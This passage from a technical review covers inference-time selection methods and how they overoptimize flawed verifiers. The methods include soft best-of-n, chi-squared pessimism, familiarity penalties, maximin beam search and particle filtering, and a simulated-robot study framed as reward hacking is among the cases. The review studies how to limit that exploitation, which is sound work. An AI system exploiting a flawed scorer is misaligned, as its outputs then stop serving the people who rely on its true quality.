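For soft best-of-n, the change in expected true quality is zero when score and true quality are uncorrelated among the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection. In the four-answer example, this happens at a temperature of about 30. The change can also be zero at a low point or a smaller peak, so it is safer to estimate true quality at several settings as well.

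Developers calibrate only once, but the calibration data can be expensive. The result of best-of-1,000 depends mostly on answers in the top 0.1% of scores, and a calibration set of 1,000 answers contains only about one such answer. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model as the source of true quality. If that source shares the verifier's errors, HedgeTune will recommend selection that is too strict.

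In their synthetic test, a language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. The researchers set true quality equal to the proxy score except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n at the best temperature had about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates.

A more realistic test used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on human feedback, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Scores from an established reward model served as true quality, and the verifiers were small models trained on its preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. In cases where true quality under best-of-n rose and then fell as the pool grew, soft best-of-n kept it at the peak with large pools. When the verifier's scores consistently conflicted with true quality, the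 best setting was to ignore them.

Soft selection sacrifices little quality with small pools if the temperature is tuned for each pool size, since the best temperature for a small pool can be close to zero. It takes almost no more computation than best-of-n with the same number of candidates. However, a developer who has the true-quality data for HedgeTune can also use those data to find the best n. In the AlpacaFarm test, best-of-n with the right n reached the same peak with fewer candidates.

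### Capping how much selection can favor an answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit selection with a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows quickly when a rule makes some answers much more likely than the base policy does. They call the method inference-time pessimism. It multiplies the base probability of an answer with score s by

w(s) = max(0, (s − c)/β)

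The cutoff c makes these weights average 1 over the sampled answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Answers below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly instead of exponentially. With β = 25, the cutoff in the four-answer example is 40, and the probabilities are 50%, 40%, 10% and 0%. Average quality is 52 if A is overrated and 82 if A is worth 90, both slightly better than soft best-of-4 at a temperature of 30.

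The guarantee concerns the shortfall in average true quality against a better policy. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers. Let C measure how much more likely the better policy makes its answers than the base policy does. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of scores, the worst-case bounds are

best-of-n with the best n: (Cε²)^(1/3)
χ² rule with the best β: (Cε²)^(1/2)

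Cutting the verifier's error by a factor of 100 shrinks the χ² bound by the same factor, but shrinks the best-of-n bound by a factor of only about 22. The χ² bound also still holds as n grows, while best-of-n can become arbitrarily worse. However, Huang and colleagues show that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also close to optimal.

Their main experiments used questions of this kind from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU (a collection of exam questions). They compared ordinary best-of-n with the χ² rule, both at 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single answer from the base policy, for the smallest of the four verifiers, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM.

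| Base policy | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, χ² rule | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, χ² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | 4.2 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

With the weak verifier, the χ² rule prevented a loss but brought only small gains. With the strong one, it lost some of the benefit of selection, most clearly for Mistral. Across all 44 combinations of base policy, task and verifier, the χ² rule did better in 28 and best-of-n in 15, with one tie. Many of the differences were within the margin of error.

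When the pool is small, the χ² rule's sampling step may accept no answer. In their experiments varying the pool size, Huang and colleagues used best-of-n when this happened. This fallback should preserve most of the early gain. They used the same answers to set the cutoff and make the final draw, so the extra computation is mainly sorting the scores.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler rule. The agent samples n answers, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. With M = 8 and 1,000 answers, it picks from the top 125. With the same M and eight or fewer answers, it picks the top scorer, as best-of-n does.

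They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the base policy, with a tie counting as half. Their bound on the shortfall, again without constants, is

E_M + M·e + 1/n

where e measures how often the verifier and true quality disagree about which of two random answers is better. E_M is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. For best-of-n, the term with e grows with the number of candidates, while here it depends on the fixed M. Under this measure, best-of-n with the right n is again close to optimal, so the advantage of the new rule is that a large n does no harm.

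Sriraman and Block offer proofs but no experiments, so the rule's benefits and drawbacks have to be calculated. The rule makes no answer more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the verifier gives top scores to a kind of bad answer that makes up 0.1% of the base policy's output, best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time. With M = 8, the rule picks one at most 0.8% of the time, however large the pool. But if such answers make up 20% of the output, the cap offers no protection, because eight times 20% is more than 100%.

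Best-of-8 has the same cap of eight. With a perfect verifier, its win rate is 89%, compared with 94% for picking from the top eighth of a very large pool. That 5-point gain requires many more candidates. Best-of-1,000 would reach 99.9% with the same verifier.

Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead gives the exponential weighting that soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson approximate. Huang and colleagues note that this weighting can fail to achieve the χ² guarantee whatever the value of β. With scores from 0 to 10 and β = 1, the KL rule can multiply an answer's probability by about 22,000, while the χ² rule multiplies it by at most 11.

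Jinnai and colleagues (2024) use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how similar the answers are to one another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls this method impractical because its computation grows with the square of n. With 512 answers, there are 130,816 pairs to compare. But if each answer is converted into a vector only once, comparing the vectors should take much less computation than writing the answers.

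### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The method that Yu, Wu and Block call caution adjusts the score of each answer separately. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the verifier's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base policy. When it makes a large error on a new answer, the answer is probably unlike those it learned from, and the verifier's score may be unreliable. The adjusted score is

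s(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where x is the question, y the answer, P the predictor's output, T the verifier's representation and λ the strength of the penalty. The agent then takes the answer with the highest adjusted score.

Unlike the rules based on scores alone, caution can reject an overrated answer outright. In the four-answer example, it picks the 80-point answer every time if A's penalty is more than 10 points larger than that answer's, but it picks A every time if A looks as familiar as the others. The proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions, so the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments.

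In these experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question and OASST scored them. The predictor learned only from unlabelled answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, then the accuracy at 512 answers, both in per cent. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH.

| Test set | Verifier only | Penalty only | Verifier and penalty |
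|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution almost removed the decline and raised the peak, so the penalty does not seem to have reduced the gain from a moderate pool of candidates. Yu, Wu and Block report a 15.5% improvement, but this compares caution's peak accuracy with the verifier's accuracy at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the improvement is 9.6 points, or 13%.

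On the other two test sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the verifier's score, so the penalty helped but the verifier made the choice worse. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the verifier ranked a long, wrong answer near the top although it lacked the required final line. In another, the caution penalty favored a short, correct answer in the required format. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

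Caution needs two additional network passes per answer, which together take about as much compute as the original scoring. Its predictor must also be trained once. Training requires no true-quality labels, but choosing λ well requires some. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5% with a light penalty and 81.0% with a heavy one. A predictor that reproduced the representations more accurately did not help, apparently because it also learned to reproduce unusual answers.

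The method depends on overrated answers being unusual. If the base policy often makes a mistake that the verifier scores highly, the method doesn't penalize it but may penalize a rare correct answer.

### Is the χ² rule too conservative?

Yu, Wu and Block call the χ² rule overly conservative because it holds back all unusual answers equally, whether or not the verifier is wrong about them. Sriraman and Block add that, in the original experiments, best-of-n with the right n mostly beat the χ² rule or matched it with fewer samples. They also construct cases where the χ² rule, even with the best β, has many times the win-rate shortfall of their own rule. Adam Block co-authored all three papers, so these criticisms are partly a revision of his own earlier work.

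Huang and colleagues report that the χ² rule and best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed similarly. They note that their theory predicts little advantage for the χ² rule on questions with right or wrong answers, and that graded measures, such as the correctness of a whole proof, might reveal a difference between the methods. Their tables favor the χ² rule because they use its best β but a fixed 8,192 candidates for best-of-n.

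The losses with strong verifiers are real, but they probably reflect the settings tried. For a given pool, a small enough β puts all the weight on the top scorer, which turns the χ² rule into best-of-n. However, it is hard to know how small β should be without measuring true quality, and a β large enough to protect against a weak verifier loses much of the benefit of a strong one.

Any cap also has a drawback that better tuning cannot remove. If only one answer in 1,000 is correct and the verifier recognizes it, best-of-1,000 succeeds 63% of the time, but a cap of eight limits success to at most 0.8%. The cap treats this answer the same as an equally rare one that the verifier overrates. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that their rule may be too conservative in practice for a similar reason.

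Caution is meant to tell the two kinds of answer apart, but its main experiments compare it with ordinary best-of-n rather than the χ² rule, so they do not settle the dispute. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, vary the strength of regularization from prompt to prompt. Their method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is. Based on their analysis, it selects strictly when the tail is light and more cautiously when extreme scores are common. This addresses unreliable extreme scores, but a verifier can also overrate a whole class of answers without giving any of them an extreme score.

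### What a cap allows over many steps

A cap that works well for one answer allows much more total risk when an agent applies it at every step. In the earlier example of a rare irreversible mistake that always gets the top score, a cap of eight still lets the risk per step rise from 0.25% to 2%, so it guarantees no more protection than choosing from eight candidates. To keep the risk for the whole run near its level without selection, the cap at each step would have to be close to one, which leaves almost no room for selection.

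This calculation leaves out any benefit from choosing better actions along the way. Measuring both effects requires experiments that apply soft selection inside a loop, whether in a robot's planner or in particle filtering, which repeatedly resamples a set of partial solutions.

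## Soft selection in a repeated loop: a robot policy with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested strict and soft selection in such a loop. A simulated robot arm chooses among up to 75 short action sequences, carries one out and chooses again, up to 40 times per episode. The verifier is a physics simulator with errors the researchers introduced deliberately, so they could check selected sequences against an accurate simulation.

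### The tasks, the scores and the errors

The base policy is π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each replanning step, it samples N action sequences, with N between 1 and 75. The verifier simulates five control steps of each sequence. The robot then executes five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and the policy samples again from new camera images.

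The tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a robot must grasp objects by a safe part, work next to a person, or avoid clutter and simulated human hands. Khattar and colleagues used four groups of tasks, each with five instructions at three difficulty levels (L0 to L2). They ran each of the 60 cases ten times per setting. An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot reaches the goal without violating any constraint.

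Each sequence's proxy score R is the average of a safety score S and a task score T:

R = 0.5S + 0.5T, with S = −min(v/5, 1)

Here v is the total number of predicted violations over the five steps and all constraints. T lies between −1 and 1 and rewards approaching, grasping and lifting the right object, moving it towards its destination and completing the goal.

Suppose the robot already holds the object. A sequence that carries it 8 cm closer to its destination but touches an obstacle during one step scores 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. A sequence that carries it 2 cm closer and touches nothing scores 0.04. Even with an accurate simulator, the formula would therefore favor the sequence with the collision, because it lets progress outweigh a violation.

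Khattar and colleagues tested three errors. The first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted position of objects along each axis. The other two change properties such as motor strength, friction and object mass, so that the simulated arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. None of the errors affects the robot's actual movements. For comparison, a "perfect" verifier applies the same formula in an accurate simulation, but it too looks only five steps ahead.

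### Average results

The robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely with a single candidate, which involves no selection. With 75 candidates, safe completion rose to 47.0% on average with the flawed verifiers and to 49.8% with the perfect one. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The verifiers' errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and about four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

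| Verifier, 75 candidates | Safe completion (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) | Predicted score of selected actions | Accurate score of the same actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 44.5 | 9.8 | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Under-responsive arm | 48.7 | 7.8 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Over-responsive arm | 47.8 | 9.5 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Position noise inflated the winning scores more than ninefold and removed almost all the benefit of the search. The other two errors inflated the scores by a little over 20% and left most of the gain in safe completion. None of the three made the robot perform worse on average than it did without selection.

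This result is mild given how much room the setup leaves for exploitation. Forty choices among 75 candidates allow up to 133 nats of divergence from the base policy, compared with 3.3 nats for one choice. One likely reason is that most of the choices hardly matter. *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 robot trajectories on a related benchmark and found that the policy's candidates differed strongly only at a few moments, such as just before a grasp.

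### Cases in which more candidates did harm

Results differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. With the over-responsive simulator, as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving a person fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With the under-responsive simulator, violations in a banana-placement task rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50, although the robot always completed the task. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect, so the examples do not show how common such reversals are.

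Some of the examples are also statistically weak. With the position noise, the robot handed over a soda can in 5 of 10 episodes with five candidates and in 1 of 10 with 75. The 90% confidence intervals for these rates overlap, at about 27–73% and 2–35%. The decline on the tasks involving a person is better supported. When Khattar and colleagues used 18 repetitions per case, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect verifier.

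Even that decline does not fit the usual pattern of exploitation, because the average predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates. But the robot reached different situations in the two sets of runs, so their average scores are hard to compare. A frying-pan task with position noise is a clearer example of exploitation. Between 5 and 75 candidates, the predicted score of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier, but it always did with the perfect one at the larger candidate counts.

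### Why a safety filter misses some violations

One response is to discard every sequence for which the simulator predicts a violation, then choose the remaining one with the highest task score. This prevents progress from outweighing a predicted collision, as it did in the earlier example, but it doesn't prevent collisions that the simulator fails to predict.

To count these missed violations, Khattar and colleagues examined 400 episodes from the two easier levels. For position noise, they applied the filter to saved decisions and varied how many of the 75 candidates it could use. The filter selected an unsafe action at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with all 75. Those 161 are only about 1% of the decisions, but an episode can contain 40 decisions.

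Part of this increase may come from which decisions they counted. With five candidates, the filter found no apparently safe action at 268 decisions, and they left these out. With 50 or more candidates, it always found one, so those results include situations that were probably more dangerous.

This problem doesn't affect the results for the two errors in the arm's response, because there Khattar and colleagues counted the actions that the robot had actually selected using the combined score. As the number of candidates grew, missed violations rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive simulator and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. A filter would have selected the same unsafe actions, because each had a predicted safety score of zero, the best possible, and so must have had the highest task score among the apparently safe candidates.

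Some episodes also contained two or more missed violations, and for all three errors, such episodes were more common when the robot had more candidates. But two missed violations may belong to one long contact, so the recurrence does not prove that the first caused the second.

Catching these cases requires information that does not depend on the same faulty prediction. A formal safety rule is not enough by itself, because such rules are reliable only if the estimated positions and assumed physics are correct, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Free Checker*, a survey of robot verifiers.

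### Soft selection with 75 candidates

Khattar and colleagues then used soft best-of-n at every replanning step, with weights exp(βRᵢ/σ). Here σ is the typical spread of scores among candidates at one step, and β replaces the temperature, so a higher β means stricter selection. They tried β values of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. For the settings they highlighted, the table shows the percentages of safe completion and violations, in that order.

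| Simulator error | Best-of-75 | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive arm | 48.7, 7.8 | 53.0, 5.2 (β = 16) |
| Over-responsive arm | 47.8, 9.5 | 52.2, 7.2 (β = 8) |
| Position noise | 44.5, 9.8 | 45.8, 8.2 (β = 2) |

For the two errors in the arm's response, these settings improved both measures. A β of 0.5 lost most of the gain because it used the scores too little. With position noise, the improvement was small.

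The best settings still favored higher-scoring sequences quite strongly. With the under-responsive simulator and β = 16, a sequence that brings the gripper 0.8 mm closer to the object than an otherwise equal one is about twice as likely to be selected. If it brings the gripper 1.6 cm closer, it is more than 400,000 times as likely. Soft selection at this setting therefore randomizes among nearly equal candidates but offers almost no protection against a large overestimate. On the hardest tasks involving a person, with the over-responsive simulator, soft selection gave 34 safe completions in 50 episodes, about the same as the 35 with best-of-75, although violations fell from nine to six.

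Soft selection's gains may also come from something other than resistance to the injected errors. With a flawed simulator, it reached 53.0% safe completion, compared with 49.8% for strict selection with the perfect verifier. The difference could be due to chance, or randomizing could help because the score covers only the next five steps. Khattar and colleagues did not test soft selection with the perfect verifier, which would have helped to separate this effect from resistance to the errors.

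They also compared the values of β on the same 60 cases they used to report the results. With 600 episodes per setting, the difference between two settings has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, so the gains of 4.3 and 4.4 points are only about one and a half standard errors. Picking the best of four equally good settings would alone produce a gain of about 2 points.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, chose the strictness of selection without using the evaluation runs. Their simulated robots replan at every step, guided by a reward model trained on comparisons of robot movements. Before deployment, Bakshi and Bose check how often the model correctly orders 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Lower accuracy leads to softer selection, and if accuracy is no better than chance, the planner ignores the model's scores.

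With reward models trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, the robot using this rule opened a drawer and slid a plate to its goal in every run, while strict search failed in 2 of 10 drawer runs and 4 of 10 plate runs. However, its return (total reward) was only 86% to 94% of that of the policy the search started from, so it would have done better without searching. On a window-opening task where search helped, the rule lost some of the benefit. The rule also relies on a trustworthy ranking of the pairs, which the simulator provided in these tests.

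Soft selection still requires generating all 75 candidates, which is slow. In *SentryVLA* (2026), a robot policy took 121 milliseconds to produce one candidate and 360 milliseconds to produce 20. If the time kept growing at the same rate, 75 would take about a second at every replanning step. Even with the perfect verifier in Khattar and colleagues' experiment, safe completion was already about 50% with five candidates, so the other 70 improved it little.

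### Reweighting safety and progress

If an error affects one part of the score more than the other, changing the weights of the two parts might help. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) fit the weights of several scores to examples with known true quality. Khattar and colleagues adapted this method by choosing, for each simulator error, the pair of weights that maximized the accurate five-step score on saved decisions. The table compares the original and fitted weights under soft selection with β = 16.

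| Simulator error | Safe completion (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive arm | 54.2 → 48.8 | 3.2 → 5.1 |
| Over-responsive arm | 52.3 → 53.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |
| Position noise | 45.5 → 47.7 | 8.5 → 9.2 |

With the over-responsive simulator, reweighting helped most on the hardest tasks involving a person. At 75 candidates, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 of 50, and episodes with a violation fell from six to two. The benefit across all cases with that simulator was small, and both measures got worse with the under-responsive simulator.

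Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights for the two response errors on only three cases, which they excluded from the evaluation. For position noise, they fitted the weights on the evaluation cases themselves, and the safety weight was zero. The robot therefore ignored predicted violations, yet actual violations rose by less than one point, which suggests that the noise had made the safety predictions nearly useless.

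The new weights also changed how strict the selection was. For the under-responsive simulator, selection became three to four times less sensitive to score differences. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

### What replanning can repair

Replanning lets a robot respond to what has happened. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction errors build up while a robot follows an old plan, and that an upper bound on the resulting loss in performance can grow exponentially with the time between replans. Khattar and colleagues' robot replans from its true position every five steps, so it can often recover quickly from a bad choice. Their averages combine these recoveries with any compounding, so neither effect can be measured separately from them.

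In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action of a simulated robot and then let its policy replan at every step. Replanning often kept the deviation from clearly growing, but rarely reduced it. In each task, the deviation reliably shrank by at least half over 24 steps in only 3 to 88 of the tested states, and did not in hundreds of others. A robot can still complete a task after a small deviation, so these figures do not measure failure.

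A verifier that guides every new plan can repeat the same mistake each time. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 300 human comparisons of attempts to open a drawer. It predicted human preferences with 97% accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but strict search failed in all 20, even though the robot replanned at every step. In a recorded run, the robot pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. The return was 76% below that of the starting policy.

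A separate warning signal can help the robot abandon a poor plan. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robot switched to its next-best plan when its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This raised success on one drawer-packing task from 67.5% to 74.0%, although the researchers had to set the threshold by hand for that task.

Khattar and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the "accurate" verifier matches the robot's world exactly. No simulator matches a physical robot's world exactly, and Cui and colleagues note that their benchmark cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. Exploitation can still carry over to hardware. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) trained policies in simulation to open a drawer, using a learned visual verifier as the reward, and then ran them on a physical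 arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before this training and 10.0% after training on the true outcome. They studied training rather than selection among candidates, so whether soft selection protects a physical robot remains untested.

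## Keeping alternatives alive: diverse beams, particle filtering and backtracking

The soft selection that Khattar and colleagues tested still committed the robot to one course of action at every step. A language model that is only writing text can instead carry several partial solutions forward, or erase steps that turn out badly, so one overrated step need not determine the outcome of the whole run. How much this helps depends on how different the surviving partial solutions are and on whether later scores reveal earlier mistakes.

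### How the risk grows with depth

Joo and Klabjan analyze a search that builds a solution over T steps. They call a partial solution viable if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded systematic error and independent, normally distributed noise. At each step, the search keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Let δₜ be a lower bound on the probability that step t replaces a viable partial solution with a non-viable one, given the search so far. Then

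P(still viable after T steps) ≤ E[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ⋯ (1 − δ_T)]

where E averages over the possible courses of the search. A step can fail because the base policy proposes no viable continuation, or because a non-viable one gets the highest score. To bound the risk of a scoring failure, Joo and Klabjan choose a cutoff and calculate the chance that every viable candidate scores below it while at least one non-viable candidate scores above it.

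Suppose each step offers one viable candidate and seven non-viable ones, and the gap in true value between them is twice the noise. The best cutoff gives a failure probability of at least 12% per step, so the theorem limits survival over ten steps to 27%. The exact failure probability is 29% per step, and about 3% of ten-step searches survive. The risk grows because the search repeats the choice. Later choices are no harder, since the noise in this model stays the same or shrinks as the solution gets longer.

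As with Dalal and colleagues' formula, this does not make search worse than no search, because an agent that picked at random would survive ten steps about once in a billion runs. The definition of viability also fits some models badly. A model that detects its own mistakes can write "that was wrong" and start again, so almost any beginning could still lead to the right answer.

A wider beam lowers the risk, because more wrong candidates must outscore the viable one before the search loses it. If the search in the example keeps two of the eight candidates instead of one, the risk per step falls from 29% to 13%, and the chance of survival over ten steps rises from 3% to 24%. That chance is still a product over steps, so at any fixed width that leaves some risk per step, it approaches zero as the solution gets longer.

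These figures also assume that the errors are independent. If the two best-scoring wrong candidates are rewordings of each other, whatever raises one score usually raises the other, and the extra place in the beam gives little protection.

### A penalty for near-copies

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, selects the beam as a set. Let sᵢ be the PRM's score for candidate i, and let qᵢ be 1 if the search keeps that candidate and 0 if not. The total score of the kept candidates is sᵀq, which differs from their total true value by the sum of the PRM's errors on them.

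The method assumes that the PRM makes similar errors on similar candidates. A matrix K records the similarity of each pair, from 0 for unrelated candidates to 1 for identical ones, based on the PRM's internal representations. Mathematically, the error is a function e in the space that this similarity measure generates, and its norm, a measure of its size and roughness, is at most B. The bound on the total error then follows in three steps:

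1. The error on candidate i equals the inner product ⟨e, kᵢ⟩, where kᵢ is the function that gives any solution's similarity to candidate i.
2. The total error is therefore ⟨e, Σqᵢkᵢ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most B times the norm of Σqᵢkᵢ.
3. The square of that norm is the sum of qᵢqⱼKᵢⱼ over all pairs, which is qᵀKq.

The total error can thus be as large as B√(qᵀKq) but no larger. Maximin search keeps the set with the highest guaranteed total:

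maximize sᵀq − B√(qᵀKq)

Suppose a beam has two places and three candidates. X scores 0.90. Y is a rewording of X, with a score of 0.88 and a similarity to X of 0.95. Z takes a different approach, with a score of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.10 to each of the others. With B = 0.5, the possible beams compare as follows.

| Candidates kept | Total score | √(qᵀKq) | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
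| X and Y | 1.78 | 1.97 | 0.79 |
| X and Z | 1.70 | 1.48 | 0.96 |
| Y and Z | 1.68 | 1.48 | 0.94 |

An ordinary beam keeps X and Y, and fails if their shared approach contains a mistake that the PRM doesn't detect. Maximin search keeps X and Z, but would keep X and Y instead if Z scored below about 0.63 or if B were below about 0.16.

With only one place, the penalty equals B for every candidate, so maximin search picks the candidate with the highest score. The method therefore cannot help an agent choose a single action that it must carry out immediately.

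Even a beam with more places gives limited protection. Joo and Klabjan prove that a beam full of similar wrong candidates is not the best set if a viable candidate is different enough from them and scores close enough to the weakest. But the best set may still exclude the viable candidate and include a dissimilar wrong one instead.

Developers also need a value for B. When no examples with known true values are available, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the PRM's scores vary between the steps of a solution. If the PRM gives a flawed solution steadily high scores, the variation is small and so is the penalty, which makes the protection weakest against confident, systematic errors.

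### What maximin search gained

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini as base policies and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Solutions had at most 30 steps. At each step, the search compared up to 16 or 64 candidates and kept 4 or 16 of them. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the four problem sets.

| Model, candidates | MATH-500, ordinary beam | MATH-500, maximin | AIME 2024, ordinary beam | AIME 2024, maximin |
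|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.2 | 63.8 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi, 64 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over the ordinary beam, but very low scores on AIME account for most of it. The rise from 4.4% to 8.9% there counts as a doubling but is little more than one additional problem out of 30. Averaging the relative gains over all four problem sets in their table gives 3% to 28%, depending on the model and the number of candidates. The average absolute gain is about two percentage points.

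The paper's text and table also differ on several AIME 2024 results. For Phi with 64 candidates, the text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, while the table gives 7.8% and 8.9%. For the ordinary beam with Qwen and 16 candidates, the text gives 10.0% and the table 8.9%.

Maximin search had the best or equal best accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons with other methods, but its average lead over best-of-n with the same number of solutions was only about 1.4 points. Best-of-n beat the ordinary beam on average in three of the four settings. Much of maximin's gain therefore recovers accuracy that the ordinary beam had lost by discarding partial solutions.

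Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by 12.7% for the ordinary beam and 1.4% for maximin search. This is good evidence that maximin search resists random error. But the noise was independent for each score, whereas the penalty is meant for errors that similar solutions share.

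On the same 100 problems without added noise, maximin search solved 79 and the ordinary beam 76. Changing the method's components gave these results:

- Leaving out a final stage that swaps candidates in and out of the beam lowered the result to 77.
- Measuring similarity from raw representations, without first scaling them to equal length, lowered it to 74.
- Using fixed values of B between 0.03 and 1 gave results from 71 to 78.

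Differences of two or three problems in 100 could easily be due to chance. But the poor result with the smallest B fits the theory, because the search then behaves almost like an ordinary beam search.

Maximin search needs no training and adds little computation. With 64 candidates and 16 places, there are about 490 trillion possible beams, so the program builds a good set greedily and then improves it by swaps. With 16 candidates, this increased the running time by 0.27%, excluding the computation for the search itself, which an ordinary beam search also requires.

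### Particle filtering: soft selection at every step

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, keep alternatives alive by chance instead of by an explicit penalty. They adapt particle filtering, a statistical method for estimating the hidden state of a changing system from noisy observations. Each particle is a partial solution. The language model extends all N particles by one step, and a PRM gives each a score wᵢ. The program then draws N particles with replacement, choosing particle i with probability

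P(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

High-scoring partial solutions tend to receive several copies, which then develop separately. Low-scoring ones often disappear but sometimes survive. The program makes N draws at every step, each the same as soft best-of-n with a temperature of 1. If the system stores and reuses its earlier calculations, generation takes about as much computation as writing N complete solutions.

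The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. "Diverse beams" runs several independent searches in parallel, so one line of reasoning cannot take over all of them.

| Base policy | One solution | Best-of-64 | Diverse beams | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
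| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering outscored diverse beams by 1.6 to 8.7 points with all four models. Puri and colleagues say it scales 4 to 16 times faster. For example, with Llama-3.1-8B, diverse beams needed 128 solutions to match particle filtering with eight. These results show that particle filtering makes better use of the same PRM, but they don't measure how often each method selected overrated steps.

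### Why particles become too similar

Repeated draws reduce variety even if the PRM scores every particle equally. With eight particles, each has a 34% chance of receiving no copies at a given step. After enough steps, all the remaining particles share the same beginning.

A persistent scoring bias speeds this up. Suppose the PRM always scores one flawed line of reasoning 0.5 higher than a sound one. In a single draw, a flawed particle is only 1.6 times as likely to be copied as a sound one. But with many particles, ten rounds multiply the ratio of flawed to sound particles by about 148, so selection that is soft at each step can be very strict over a whole run.

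Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that PRMs often score partial solutions higher than their chances of success justify. Since a PRM's early scores are also its least informative, this overconfidence can eliminate good alternatives. To detect this, they calculate the effective sample size from the selection probabilities pᵢ:

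ESS = 1 / Σpᵢ²

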